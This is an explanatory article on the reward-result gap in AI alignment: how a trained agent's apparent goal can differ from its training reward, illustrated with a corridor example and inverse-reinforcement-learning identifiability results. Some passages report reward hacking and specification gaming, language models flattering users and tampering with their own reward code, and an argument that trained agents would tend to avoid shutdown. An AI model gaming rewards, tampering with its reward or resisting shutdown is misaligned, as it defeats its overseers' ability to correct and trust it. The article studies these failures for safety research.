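# The gap between what an agent was optimised for and what it appears to pursue

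## The reward-result gap and the objectives it separates

In AI safety research, the reward-result gap is the difference between the reward function that developers used to train an agent and the reward function that the agent's behaviour appears to maximise. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), a research plan from DeepMind, introduced the term. Developers choose the reward function and can often inspect it, but they don't directly choose the behaviour that results. An agent that earned the highest possible reward in training may behave quite differently in a situation that training didn't cover.

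Discussions of such failures often conflate four things: what the designers wanted, what they rewarded, what the agent appears to pursue, and what objective, if any, exists inside the trained system. The reward-result gap concerns only the second and third. Each of the four has several names, so a very small example will help settle the vocabulary before the definition.

### Reward and policy in a five-square corridor

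In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts in an environment, such as a game or a simulation. At each step, the agent receives an observation and takes an action, and a reward function assigns the step a number, called the reward. The agent's policy is a rule that takes the history so far (all past observations and actions) and returns a probability for each possible next action. A learning algorithm gradually changes the policy so that the agent collects more reward.

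In a simple example, an agent moves along a corridor of five squares, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. It starts on square 3, observes its own position and the position of a coin, and moves one square left or right at each step. If it moves into an end wall, it stays where it is. Throughout training, the coin is at the right end, on square 5. The reward function gives a reward of 1 when the agent first reaches the coin and 0 at every other step.

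Most reinforcement learning also discounts, which means that a reward counts for less the later it arrives. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward on the first move counts in full, a reward on the second move counts 0.9, and a reward on the third counts 0.81. The quantity to maximise is the discounted sum, or return:

$$G = r_1 + 0.9\,r_2 + 0.9^2\,r_3 + 0.9^3\,r_4 + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward on move $t$. An agent that goes straight to the right reaches the coin on its second move and earns a return of 0.9, the highest possible from square 3. An agent that first steps left and then turns round reaches it on its fourth move and earns $0.9^3$, or about 0.73. An agent that never reaches the coin earns 0. Without the discount, every policy that eventually reached the coin would earn the same return.

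Suppose training ends with a policy that always moves right, which is optimal in every situation that came up in training. The developers then test or deploy the agent in a corridor where the coin lies at the left end, on square 1. The agent still walks right, so its return under the unchanged reward function is 0, whereas going left would have earned 0.9. The reward function no longer affects what the agent does. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) points out that once training is over, a system's actions depend on what training produced, not on the objective that guided it.

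The corridor has a reward function that fits in one sentence. For tasks such as writing a good summary nobody knows how to write one, and developers instead train a reward model, a second learned system that estimates how much reward a piece of behaviour deserves. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, trained theirs mainly on comparisons. An annotator watched two clips of an agent playing a video game, each about 1.7 seconds long, and marked which one was better or that they were equally good. The researchers discarded pairs that the annotator could not compare. The model then had to predict the choices, on the assumption that

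$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}}$$

where $R(A)$ is the total reward that the model assigns to clip $A$. In the corridor, a model that pays 1 for touching the coin and 0 for everything else would give a clip with the coin a probability of $e/(e+1)$, about 0.73, of beating a clip without it. Training adjusts the model's numbers until its predicted probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. The agent then trains on the model's output as if it were an ordinary reward. Whether a person wrote the reward function or a model learned it, "training reward" is a convenient name for the one that the agent trained on.

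Inverse reinforcement learning starts from a policy, or a record of behaviour, and looks for a reward function on which that behaviour would score well, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from the reward function and looks for a policy. Applied to the corridor agent in training, the inverse method cannot distinguish "reach the coin" from "reach the right end", because moving right twice is the best behaviour under both reward functions. In the test run, the agent walks away from the coin, which a reward on the right end explains and a reward on the coin does not. The reward on the right end is therefore the agent's apparent goal. In real cases the apparent goal is seldom this clear, because behaviour usually fits many reward functions at once.

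### The definition and its place in reward modelling

Leike and colleagues define the reward-result gap as the difference between the reward model that trained the agent and the reward function that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover from the agent's policy. They describe the recovered function in passing as "the reward function the agent *seems* to be optimizing". For the corridor agent, the training reward is for reaching the coin, and the recovered reward is for reaching the right end. The two rewards agree in every training layout but differ in the test.

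The definition covers the whole policy, including its responses to histories that have never occurred. An agent that always moves right therefore has a reward-result gap on the last day of training, even though it has never failed. Moving the coin only reveals the gap. This is also why the definition includes the word "perfect". An actual observer sees a finite number of runs and has to guess at the rest, so any gap reported from experiments is an estimate of the one Leike and colleagues defined.

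The definition does not mention what the designers wanted, so a gap can exist even when the agent does what they hoped. Suppose the designers wanted the agent to collect the coin but carelessly wrote a reward for reaching square 5, and training happened to produce a policy that heads for the coin. In the test layout, this agent turns left and collects the coin, as the designers hoped, although its apparent goal differs from its training reward. The gap is lucky in this case. In most of the literature it is a danger, but the term applies to the mismatch whether it is good or bad.

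The concept came out of a particular plan for aligning AI systems, that is, for getting them to act as their users intend. Leike and colleagues proposed to split the work in two: learn a reward model that captures the user's intentions, then train a policy to maximise it. They listed five challenges for this plan:

- the amount of feedback that an accurate reward model requires;
- the distribution of feedback, since the model has to be right about situations that the agent has not yet visited;
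- reward hacking, in which the agent exploits loopholes in the process that determines the reward;
- unacceptable outcomes, which are so costly that the agent must avoid them even while learning;
- the reward-result gap.

The challenges of feedback and most forms of reward hacking concern the quality of the reward model. The reward-result gap covers failures that can still occur when the reward model is right, because of problems such as sparse rewards or too little exploration. Leike and colleagues considered ten approaches to the five challenges and matched only three to the gap: adversarial training, estimates of uncertainty, and a better inductive bias (the built-in tendency of a learning system to prefer some solutions over others). Giving feedback while the agent is still training addresses the two feedback challenges and reward hacking, but they did not match it to the gap.

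The gap also limits one of the plan's main attractions. Leike and colleagues argue that a separate reward model lets developers distinguish an agent's objective from its behaviour, because anyone who understands the reward function knows what the agent is optimising for. They support the plan with a short existence argument. If the set of histories in which the agent behaves as the user wants is not empty, some reward function exists whose optimal policies always stay inside that set. One example is a function that rewards the agent every few steps if and only if its history so far belongs to the set. The argument is sound, but it covers only optimal policies. A trained policy may fall short of optimal, or may be optimal only in the situations that training supplied. In either case, a developer who understands the reward function knows what the agent should have pursued, but not necessarily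 what it does pursue.

They suggest that, depending on the kind of gap, developers may need to fit the reward model to the agent's particular weaknesses as well as to the user's intentions, for instance by shaping it to steer the agent away from unsafe states. In the corridor, this could mean a small extra reward for every step towards the coin. Such a reward deliberately departs from a plain statement of the goal to bring the agent's behaviour closer to it, so a difference between the intended goal and the training reward is not always a mistake.

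### Specifications, objectives and a table of terms

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a DeepMind paper, introduced a set of small test environments. Each has a reward function, which determines the reward the agent receives, and a "performance function", hidden from the agent, which records whether it behaves as its designers intend. The paper classes environments where the two functions differ as specification problems and those where they are the same as robustness problems. This scheme separates the intended goal from the training reward, but it has no term for the goal that a trained agent appears to have.

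A three-part vocabulary followed in 2018, when Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini wrote the opening post of DeepMind's safety research blog. Vika (2018) announced the blog that September in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*. Within two months, Alexander (2018) credited it with the contrast between "ideal" and "revealed" specifications in *AI and safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers. Alexander added that the problem is not restricted to machine learning, or even to software, although machine learning creates new ways to run into it.

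*Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) explains the terms to policymakers using a robot that has to move a mug. The ideal specification is a hypothetical full description of what the designer wants: the mug arrives within a certain time and nothing breaks. The design specification is what the designer builds in, perhaps a formula that rewards keeping a distance from other objects and penalises slowness or a wrong location. The revealed specification is what the robot does once it is in use. In another example from the paper, a firm wants its staff to understand a topic (ideal), requires them to attend a yearly training session (design), and gets employees who sit through the session and mostly ignore it (revealed). The employees meet the design specification in full, so the gap is entirely between the ideal and the design.

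Rudner and Toner treat any mismatch as a reason to look for a better design specification. One obstacle they list is that a system may fail to learn even a simple objective if reaching it takes many decisions in sequence. Under Leike and colleagues' definition, this obstacle produces a reward-result gap, even though the design specification may be correct. The three-part scheme allows for this case but does not name it.

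Hubinger and colleagues call the learning algorithm the base optimiser, and the criterion by which it selects among possible systems the base objective. In reinforcement learning this is generally the expected return, so it corresponds to the training reward. They argue that training may sometimes produce a system that is itself an optimiser, meaning that it searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. They call such a system a mesa-optimiser, after the Greek for "below", and its objective the mesa-objective. "Internal objective" is a plainer name. The third objective, the behavioural objective, is the one that the system's behaviour appears to optimise. They define it formally as the result of perfect inverse reinforcement learning and credit Leike and colleagues for the idea.

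Outer alignment is the problem of closing the gap between the base objective and what the programmers intend, and inner alignment is the problem of closing the gap between the base objective and the internal objective. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate inner alignment with an agent that learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red. The reward function gives a reward of 1 for reaching a door, but during training, rewarding the agent for reaching something red would give the same result every time. In a new maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the agent may go to a door, in which case they call it robustly aligned, or it may navigate just as reliably to the red objects, in which case they call it pseudo-aligned.

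The corridor agent looks like the pseudo-aligned one from the outside, but this does not establish an inner alignment problem. The policy "always move right" could be a table with the same entry for every situation. Such a table can have a reward-result gap because it has a training reward and an apparent goal. But it has no internal objective, so it cannot have an inner alignment problem in the strict sense used by Hubinger and colleagues. They regard a misaligned internal objective as one cause of a reward-result gap, in which the agent's behaviour follows an internal objective that differs from the base objective. There are other causes, and a system can have a behavioural objective without optimising anything. Their example is a bottle cap, which has a trivial behavioural objective.

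| | Leike and colleagues | Rudner and Toner | Hubinger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Intended goal** | the user's intentions | ideal specification | the programmers' intended goal |
| **Training reward** | reward function or reward model | design specification | base objective |
| **Internal objective** | no term | no term | mesa-objective |
| **Apparent goal** | reward function from perfect inverse reinforcement learning | revealed specification | behavioural objective |
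| **Intended goal against training reward** | design specification problem | misspecification | outer alignment problem |
| **Training reward against internal objective** | no term | no term | inner alignment problem |
| **Training reward against apparent goal** | reward-result gap | no separate term | reward-result gap |

The terms are less interchangeable than the table suggests. Rudner and Toner's revealed specification is the observed behaviour itself, whereas the apparent goal is a reward function inferred from behaviour, so it is uncertain. The internal objective and the apparent goal can also differ within one system. An agent may have an internal objective but search for ways to achieve it so badly that nobody could infer the objective from its behaviour.

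A more serious confusion concerns the definition of the gap itself. Hubinger and colleagues first repeat Leike and colleagues' definition correctly, then restate it as a possible difference between what a learned algorithm is observed to do and what its programmers want. This restatement is wider because it compares behaviour with intentions instead of with the training reward. It therefore also includes every case in which the agent does exactly what the reward function rewards and the reward function is at fault. Later in the paper, when discussing robustness, they return to the narrow definition and compare the training reward with the reward reconstructed from behaviour. The narrow definition is more useful because the wide one doesn't separate outer alignment from everything that can go wrong after it.

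Newer texts use the terms differently again. *AI Deception* (2025) defines the inner alignment problem as the one that remains once the reward function is perfect, which is how to make a model pursue the intended objective and not a correlated proxy. This definition does not require search inside the system, so it would count the corridor agent as an inner alignment failure even if the agent were a lookup table. *Alignment via Generalization* (October 2026) uses "alignment" for the whole problem of a system learning from a stand-in that differs from the objective people really have, which the older vocabulary calls outer alignment. Readers who see "alignment gap" or "inner misalignment" in a recent paper have to check which two rows of the table the writer is comparing.

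### Four kinds of failure

A recording of the corridor agent walking away from the coin is not enough to establish what went wrong. If the designers wrote a reward of 1 for reaching square 5, the agent has just earned 0.9, the maximum, so it has no reward-result gap and the designers rewarded the wrong thing. If they wrote a reward of 1 for reaching the coin, the agent has earned 0 and there is a gap. The policy and the recording are the same in both cases, which differ only in the training reward. The remedy depends on which reward was used, because the designers need to rewrite the reward function in the first case, while in the second they can keep it but have to change something else about the training, for example by moving the coin around.

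Learned reward models complicate this slightly. If annotators only compare clips from corridors with the coin on the right, a model that rewards reaching the coin and a model that rewards reaching square 5 predict their choices equally well. The ambiguity can therefore arise in the reward model, before any agent trains on it. An agent that maximises the square 5 model's reward walks right and has no reward-result gap.

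In the standard case of **reward hacking**, or specification gaming, an agent maximises a flawed reward. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Rudner and Toner mention a boat in a racing game that circled in a harbour and repeatedly set itself on fire because this earned more points than finishing the race.

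Leike and colleagues illustrate the reward-result gap with an early experiment by Ibarz and colleagues, who trained agents on nine Atari video games without showing them the score. The agents learned instead from an expert's demonstrations and a reward model. In most runs the annotator was a program whose preferences followed the true game score, so the intended goal was known exactly, which is rare in this field. The reward model normally kept learning alongside the agent, from up to 6,800 comparisons. In a separate test, the researchers froze the finished reward model from the most successful run on each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch.

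Training new agents with a finished, frozen reward model did not significantly help learning in any of the nine games. In three of them (Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye), the new agents ended up far worse than those that had trained with a model still receiving feedback. As training went on in these three games, the reward according to the frozen model rose steeply while the actual game score collapsed. The agents had found behaviour that the model overvalued, and without further feedback this error went uncorrected.

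In the table's terms, the intended goal was the game score, the training reward came from the frozen model, and the agents' apparent goal was close to that reward. The failure was a mismatch between the intended goal and the training reward. Leike and colleagues accordingly reproduce one of the plots under reward hacking and treat the reward-result gap as a separate challenge. The evidence is limited because the curves come from a single run per game. A rising curve also shows only that an agent improved by the model's standard, not that inverse reinforcement learning would recover the model exactly. Still, an agent with an unrelated goal would be unlikely to raise the model's reward so much.

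Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when the reward model was frozen. When feedback continued, annotators could mark down an exploit once it appeared often enough, and the researchers concluded that a human in the loop was an effective safeguard in Atari games. That conclusion has not carried over to harder tasks. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, calls specification gaming very common and hard to avoid. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators but no better at being correct, a problem that feedback cannot fix when the people giving it are fooled.

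Reward tampering, in which the agent interferes with the machinery that computes the reward, fits the scheme less well. For example, an agent might head for a switch in the corridor that writes a 1 into the memory cell where the reward is stored. The agent maximises its training reward if that means the number in the cell, but there is a reward-result gap if it means the designers' rule, "1 on first reaching the coin", because the agent is pursuing something else. Leike and colleagues class tampering as a form of reward hacking. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that it can also be seen as learning the wrong goal from a correct reward. Both descriptions are defensible, and the choice between them depends on what one takes the training reward to be.

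An agent trained with a correct reward can still appear to pursue another goal, as the corridor agent with the coin reward does. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a better-documented example, an agent in a simulated three-dimensional world that had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed between episodes. It earned a positive reward for each correct sphere and a negative one for each mistake. In training, it learned to follow a partner bot that knew the order. The researchers then replaced this bot with one that always took a wrong order. The agent could observe its negative rewards and could have stopped following to explore, but it kept following the bot, skilfully avoiding every obstacle, as the negative rewards accumulated.

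The reward function had rewarded only the correct order throughout, so it had no flaw to exploit. The agent's apparent goal was to follow its partner. Shah and colleagues say they base this attribution on behaviour alone. Their account does not require the agent to represent a goal internally. Like the reward-result gap, it concerns the apparent goal and leaves open what the internal objective is.

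*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* notes that a system can receive an imperfect goal and also generalise badly from it. In the corridor, suppose the designers want the coin brought back to square 3 but write a reward only for reaching it. Training with the coin on the right again produces an agent that always moves right. In the test layout, it fails by both the designers' standard and the reward function's. If the designers add the return trip to the reward but never move the coin during training, the next agent may well run to square 5 and back, wherever the coin is. If they move the coin during training but leave the reward unchanged, the agent will find the coin and stay there.

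*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes how researchers trained language models in environments that allowed minor specification gaming, such as telling users what they wanted to hear. The flawed reward encouraged this flattery. Occasionally the models generalised beyond the exploits they had practised and tampered with their own code to change their reward function. In such cases, it takes some care to separate the behaviour that the reward directly reinforced from the behaviour that arose through generalisation.

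**No stable goal.** Some failures have no apparent goal. When Shah and colleagues flipped the sphere agent's view of the world upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) calls this capability misgeneralisation, meaning that the policy acts incompetently in conditions that differ from training. Formally there is still a reward-result gap, and Leike and colleagues count unfinished or unstable training among its causes. But the reward function inferred from the agent's behaviour is uninformative. If a corridor agent shuttles forever between squares 3 and 4, someone can always write a reward function that rewards exactly this shuttling, but it doesn't predict what the agent would do in a longer corridor.

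The difference matters in practice because incompetence often does less harm than competent pursuit of the wrong goal. In the sphere world, doing nothing or moving at random usually earned 0 or 1, while the agent that competently followed the wrong bot got a large negative score. Fixing incompetence can also make pursuit of the wrong goal worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* considers an agent that plans with a learned model of the world and a learned estimate of reward. A more accurate world model makes blunders less likely, but if the reward estimate is systematically biased, the same improvement lets the agent plan more effectively towards the wrong goal.

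Shah and colleagues use two conditions to distinguish the two kinds of failure. First, the system must still be capable of the intended task in the new setting, by which they mean that a little further tuning would get it to perform the task well. Second, there must be some other, non-trivial task at which it is already close to optimal. The sphere agent easily meets the second condition because it follows a moving partner through a field of obstacles, which is a non-trivial task. The corridor agent is harder to classify. It reaches the right end by the shortest route, so "get to the right end" describes a task that it performs perfectly, but "output *right* whatever the input" describes the same policy just as well without referring to any task.

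## Inferring the apparent goal and comparing it with the training reward

The corridor agent's apparent goal, reaching the right end, was easy to infer from one test run. For most agents, finding the apparent goal means solving an inverse reinforcement learning problem, and even a perfect record of behaviour is usually consistent with many different rewards. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, and some can be resolved by observing the agent in new situations, but some remains no matter what anyone observes.

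### Recovering a reward from a policy

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell worked out the basic condition in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They assumed that the agent acts optimally and that the observer knows how the environment responds to each action. A policy is optimal under a reward function exactly when no single change of action would pay. In every state, following the policy must bring at least as much discounted reward as taking some other action once and then returning to the policy. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the condition in matrix form:

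$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0 \quad \text{for every action } a$$

Here $R$ lists the reward for arriving in each state and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The matrix $P_\pi$ contains the transition probabilities between states under the policy, and $P_a$ contains those under action $a$. The product $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$ adds up discounted rewards to give the value of arriving in each state and following the policy from there.

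In the corridor with the coin on the right, suppose that a run ends when the agent reaches square 5, and write $x_1$ to $x_5$ for the unknown rewards of the five squares. For an agent that always moves right, the condition at square 3 compares arriving on square 4 with arriving on square 2:

$$x_4 + 0.9\,x_5 \;\ge\; x_2 + 0.9\,x_3 + 0.81\,x_4 + 0.729\,x_5$$

A reward of 1 on square 5 and 0 elsewhere satisfies this, since 0.9 is more than 0.729. A reward of 0 everywhere also satisfies it, as it would for any policy, because every policy then earns the same return. The reward could also be 1 on square 5 and some amount on square 2, provided that amount is no more than 0.171. At exactly 0.171, an agent that shuttled between squares 2 and 3 forever would earn a return of 0.9, the same as by walking to the right end. The observer learns only that the true reward satisfies these inequalities.

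Ng and Russell suggested choosing among the rewards that fit the agent's behaviour by finding the one under which its actions beat the next-best actions by the largest total margin, with a penalty for large rewards. This avoids the zero reward, whose margin is always 0, but it can't distinguish "reach the coin" from "reach the right end", because their margins are identical in every training layout. The rule also favours some explanations over others without adding evidence for them.

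Strict optimality is a poor assumption for most real agents. If an agent at square 3 goes right nine times in ten, it is optimal only under rewards that make left and right equally good. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning assumes instead that the agent takes better actions with higher probability:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)}}, \qquad Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')], \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_b e^{Q(s,b)}$$

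$Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $V(s)$ is the value of being in state $s$. The method looks for the reward $r$ that makes the recorded actions most probable. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) explains that economists reached the same equations from a different assumption, that random shocks disturb a person's preferences at each choice. For the agent that goes right nine times in ten, the values of right and left must differ by the natural logarithm of 9, about 2.2. The corridor agent never goes left, which would require an infinite difference, so the method can only approach this case as a limit.

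The Bayesian version, due to Ramachandran and Amir (2007), keeps a probability for every candidate reward instead of choosing one. It starts from a prior $P(R)$ and updates it on the recorded states and actions $D$:

$$P(R \mid D) \;\propto\; P(R) \prod_t P(a_t \mid s_t, R)$$

Suppose an observer gives "reach the coin", "reach the right end" and the zero reward equal prior probabilities, and assumes that a noisy agent would move right with probability 0.9 at each step under either goal and 0.5 under the zero reward. A training run of two moves to the right then has probability 0.81 under each goal and 0.25 under the zero reward. After ten such runs, each goal is about 127,000 times as probable as the zero reward. Without noise, the zero reward is compatible with any behaviour, but with noise it predicts random movement, which fits these runs poorly. The two goals remain equally probable after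 any number of training runs, so only the prior can favour one of them.

### What new environments can settle

Amin and Singh separate two reasons why a reward is hard to identify. **Representational unidentifiability** covers differences between rewards that no behaviour could reveal in any environment. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same choices as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, because adding a constant to every reward or multiplying them all by the same positive number doesn't change any decision. They also include the constant reward here, since it is compatible with any optimal behaviour. **Experimental unidentifiability** arises when two rewards would lead to different behaviour in some environment, but not in the one where the observer watched the agent.

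New environments, such as the corridor's test layout, can resolve only the experimental kind of ambiguity. Amin and Singh give an example in a grid, where an agent always takes the shortest path to a square *x*. It may value only *x*, or it may also value a square *y* along the way. When the experimenters move the walls so that *x* is at least 11 steps away and *y* at most four, the agent goes to *y*. This shows that it values *y* and limits how much more it can value *x*.

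An experimenter who can build any environment provably needs very few of them to infer an agent's reward. The experimenter first finds the states with the highest and lowest rewards by letting the agent choose between pairs of states. One environment can hold many pairs, so each experiment halves the number of candidates. For every other state, the agent then chooses between staying there and a gamble that leads to either the best or the worst state. Adjusting the odds until the agent is indifferent places the state's reward on a scale from 0 to 1. The number of experiments grows only with $\log(d/\varepsilon)$, where $d$ is the number of states and $\varepsilon$ the permitted error.

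Real experimenters have less freedom. Amin and Singh simulated agents on a 10-by-10 grid in which one square gave a reward of 10, five gave 1 and the rest gave nothing. When they observed agents in only one maze, the inferred reward for at least one square was off by more than 5, even with the best combination of maze and settings. Adding mazes chosen to rule out as many candidate rewards as possible was an effective way to reduce the ambiguity.

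Inferring the goal this way depends on the agent behaving optimally in each new maze. A program that plans a new route each time may do so, but a trained policy may make errors when the walls are unfamiliar, and the observer would then mistake those errors for a preference.

Amin and Singh attach rewards to states. If a reward can also depend on the move between two states, there is a further family of rewards that behaviour cannot tell apart. Ng, Harada and Russell described it in 1999 under the name potential-based shaping. Take any function $\Phi$, called a potential, that assigns a number to each state, and define a new reward:

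$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Let the potential in the corridor equal the number of the square. With a discount factor of 0.9, shaping adds $0.9 \times 4 - 3 = 0.6$ to the reward for moving from square 3 to square 4, and $0.9 \times 2 - 3 = -1.2$ for moving from 3 to 2. It changes no decision, even though it appears to strongly favour going right. An agent that walks right from square 3 and then keeps pushing against the wall receives shaping rewards of 0.6, then 0.5, then −0.5 at every further step, for a discounted total of −3. If it walks left instead, it receives −1.2, then −1.1, then −0.1 at every further step, also totalling −3. Shaping lowers every policy's return from a given starting square by the same amount, because all the potentials except that square's cancel out.

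The cancellation holds only over the whole future. After two moves, the totals are 1.05 for the agent that went right and −2.19 for the one that went left, so an observer who compares short clips could easily mistake shaping for a goal. The cancellation also depends on the exact formula. A plain bonus for each step to the right, with no penalty for stepping back, would reward an agent for pacing back and forth. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) report in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that any additive change other than shaping alters the optimal policies for some reward and some environment. When rewards can depend on the whole transition, shaping is therefore part of representational unidentifiability, and no change of environment will reveal it as long as the discount factor stays the same.

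Results from 2025 and 2026 describe the remaining ambiguity exactly for noisy agents of the maximum-entropy kind. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) restates a formula for every reward that fits a given policy:

$$r_t(s,a) = \log \pi_t(a \mid s) + \nu_t(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\nu_{t+1}(s')]$$

The function $\nu$ can be any function that is 0 at the end of the run. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) gives the corresponding result for agents with no fixed end, including the converse, that rewards inducing the same policy differ only by such a term. If $\nu$ is 0 throughout, the reward is the logarithm of the policy. For the agent that goes right nine times in ten, the reward is −0.11 for going right and −2.30 for going left. This reward fits the behaviour perfectly but does not explain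 it, because it only rewards the agent for what it already tends to do.

Inferring a single reward function from behaviour requires an assumption from outside the data. Economists often fix the reward of a reference action, such as doing nothing, at 0. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* extends this to fixing an average reward over the actions in each state, which also leaves exactly one solution. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* instead looks for rewards with a simple structure, such as being 0 almost everywhere. These assumptions are easier to justify for a shopper who can decline to buy than for a neural network with no natural "do nothing" action.

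It isn't always necessary to choose among the rewards that fit a policy. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proves that they all give the same difference in value between any two policies, as long as the environment and the discount factor stay the same. The exact reward matters when either changes, and developers who worry about a gap between the training reward and the apparent goal usually want to know what happens under changed conditions.

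Observing the agent under changed conditions can also supply the missing evidence. *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) showed that observing a noisy agent under two discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can determine the reward up to a constant. In their setting, the reward depends on the state and the action but not on where the action leads. The expected value in the formula above changes with the environment, so two rewards that predict the same behaviour in one environment will generally predict different behaviour in another. The survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions a less demanding result. If the environments differ enough in how actions lead to new states, an inferred reward will carry over to a new environment even though the observer has not fully identified it.

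None of this helps with situations that never came up in training. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the shaping result to very general state and action spaces and shows that the reward can also take any value on events that have probability zero under the agent's policy. The corridor's test layout is an example, because if the coin was never on the left during training, the training runs put no limit on the reward for reaching it there.

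In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) define the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions under which the trained agent's action is the best one in every state it visited during training. Their example is CoinRun, a video game much like the corridor. The coin was always at the end of the level in training, so the set includes rewards for reaching the coin and rewards for reaching the end of the level.

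They use the set of reward functions compatible with training to argue that a trained agent would probably avoid being shut down in a new situation. The agent can enter the shutdown state only once, but it can return to certain other states repeatedly. If a reward function makes shutdown the best choice, and the agent discounts the future only slightly, shutdown must carry a higher reward than any of those states. Swapping shutdown's reward with that of one such state produces a reward function that still fits training but makes shutdown a bad choice. With $n$ such states, at least $n/(n+1)$ of the compatible reward functions favour avoiding shutdown, which is 90% when $n$ is 9.

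The counting argument also assumes that rewards are never negative and that the new situation leads to no state seen in training. To turn the proportion into a probability, Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns a goal at all and that training picks this goal at random from the set. Real learning systems have an inductive bias, which could favour either kind of goal, so the 90% figure is a better guide to the size of the ambiguity than to any particular agent.

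### Separating the goal from the planner

Every method so far assumes a fixed link between reward and behaviour: the agent is either optimal or noisy in a known way. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens when the observer doesn't know the link. They call it the planner, a function that takes a reward and returns a policy. An observer sees only the policy and must work out both the reward and the planner. Many pairs would produce an agent that always moves right in the corridor:

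| Reward | Planner |
|---|---|
| 1 for reaching the right end | chooses the best actions |
| −1 for reaching the right end | chooses the worst actions |
| 1 for each attempt to move right | chooses the best next step and ignores the future |
| 1 for reaching the coin | always returns "move right", whatever the reward |
| 0 everywhere | always returns "move right", whatever the reward |

For any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward, even if it is only a planner that ignores the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows the policy and the environment perfectly, so further observation cannot help. They also apply an earlier result that, whatever policy a helper adopts for someone whose reward it doesn't know, there is a possible reward under which that policy loses at least half as much as the worst possible choice could lose.

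Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the usual remedy, preferring simple explanations, favours degenerate pairs of planner and reward, such as the zero reward and a planner that always returns the observed policy. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the object. A program that outputs a pair compatible with the policy needs only a few extra lines to generate the policy, by applying the planner to the reward, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. A program that outputs the policy also needs only a few extra lines to generate a degenerate pair, so degenerate pairs are among the simplest. A reasonable account of a human being would need much more information, such as how strongly each bias affects each kind of decision.

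Choosing the simplest explanation also doesn't distinguish a reward from its opposite. If a planner and a reward together produce the policy, then so do the reversed planner and the negated reward, and the reversal takes very little code. The explanation that a person competently pursues happiness is therefore almost as simple as the explanation that they pursue misery but always choose the actions least likely to bring it about.

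Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that program length depends on the programming language, and that a contrived language could make the right answer the shortest. They call their claim about the complexity of human preferences a conjecture and support it with evidence such as disagreement between cultures about what counts as rational.

One objection to that conjecture is that the shortest description of a policy may specify the true planner and the true reward. Each degenerate pair would then have to contain that description, so none could be much shorter than the true pair. Similarly, simplicity is a good guide in physics even though one could replace the laws of nature and the starting conditions with a bare list of observations. The objection is strongest for agents that actually contain something like a planner and a reward. The shortest description of a human may instead describe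 neurons and chemistry without mentioning a reward. Even if the objection succeeds, the negated pair is still almost as simple as the true one.

The ambiguity matters less to a developer who only wants to predict an agent's behaviour. All the pairs in the table predict the same behaviour in every corridor, so the developer doesn't need to choose between them until somebody changes the planner or gives the reward to another system. Further training might change the planner. An agent that planned badly but had the coin as its goal would then start to find it, whereas a competent agent whose goal was the right end would get there more reliably.

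Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about rationality or preferences that observation alone can't supply. People evidently share some, because they often agree about what others want and when others are being foolish. Developers of a trained agent also know its training reward and learning algorithm, and can run further experiments on it. Shah and colleagues use this extra information to separate ability from goal by requiring that a little tuning should restore the intended behaviour. Leike and colleagues build an assumption about competence into their definition of the reward-result gap, because a reward function that the agent "seems to be optimizing" presupposes a planner that optimises.

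If the observer must assume a planner, we need to know how much error a slightly wrong assumption causes. Suppose the corridor has a treat on square 2 worth 0.6 and a coin on square 5 worth 1, and a run ends when the agent reaches either. An impatient agent with a discount factor of 0.5 values the coin at 0.5 at the start, so it takes the treat. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.9 will conclude that the treat is worth at least 0.9, which is 50% more than its true value.

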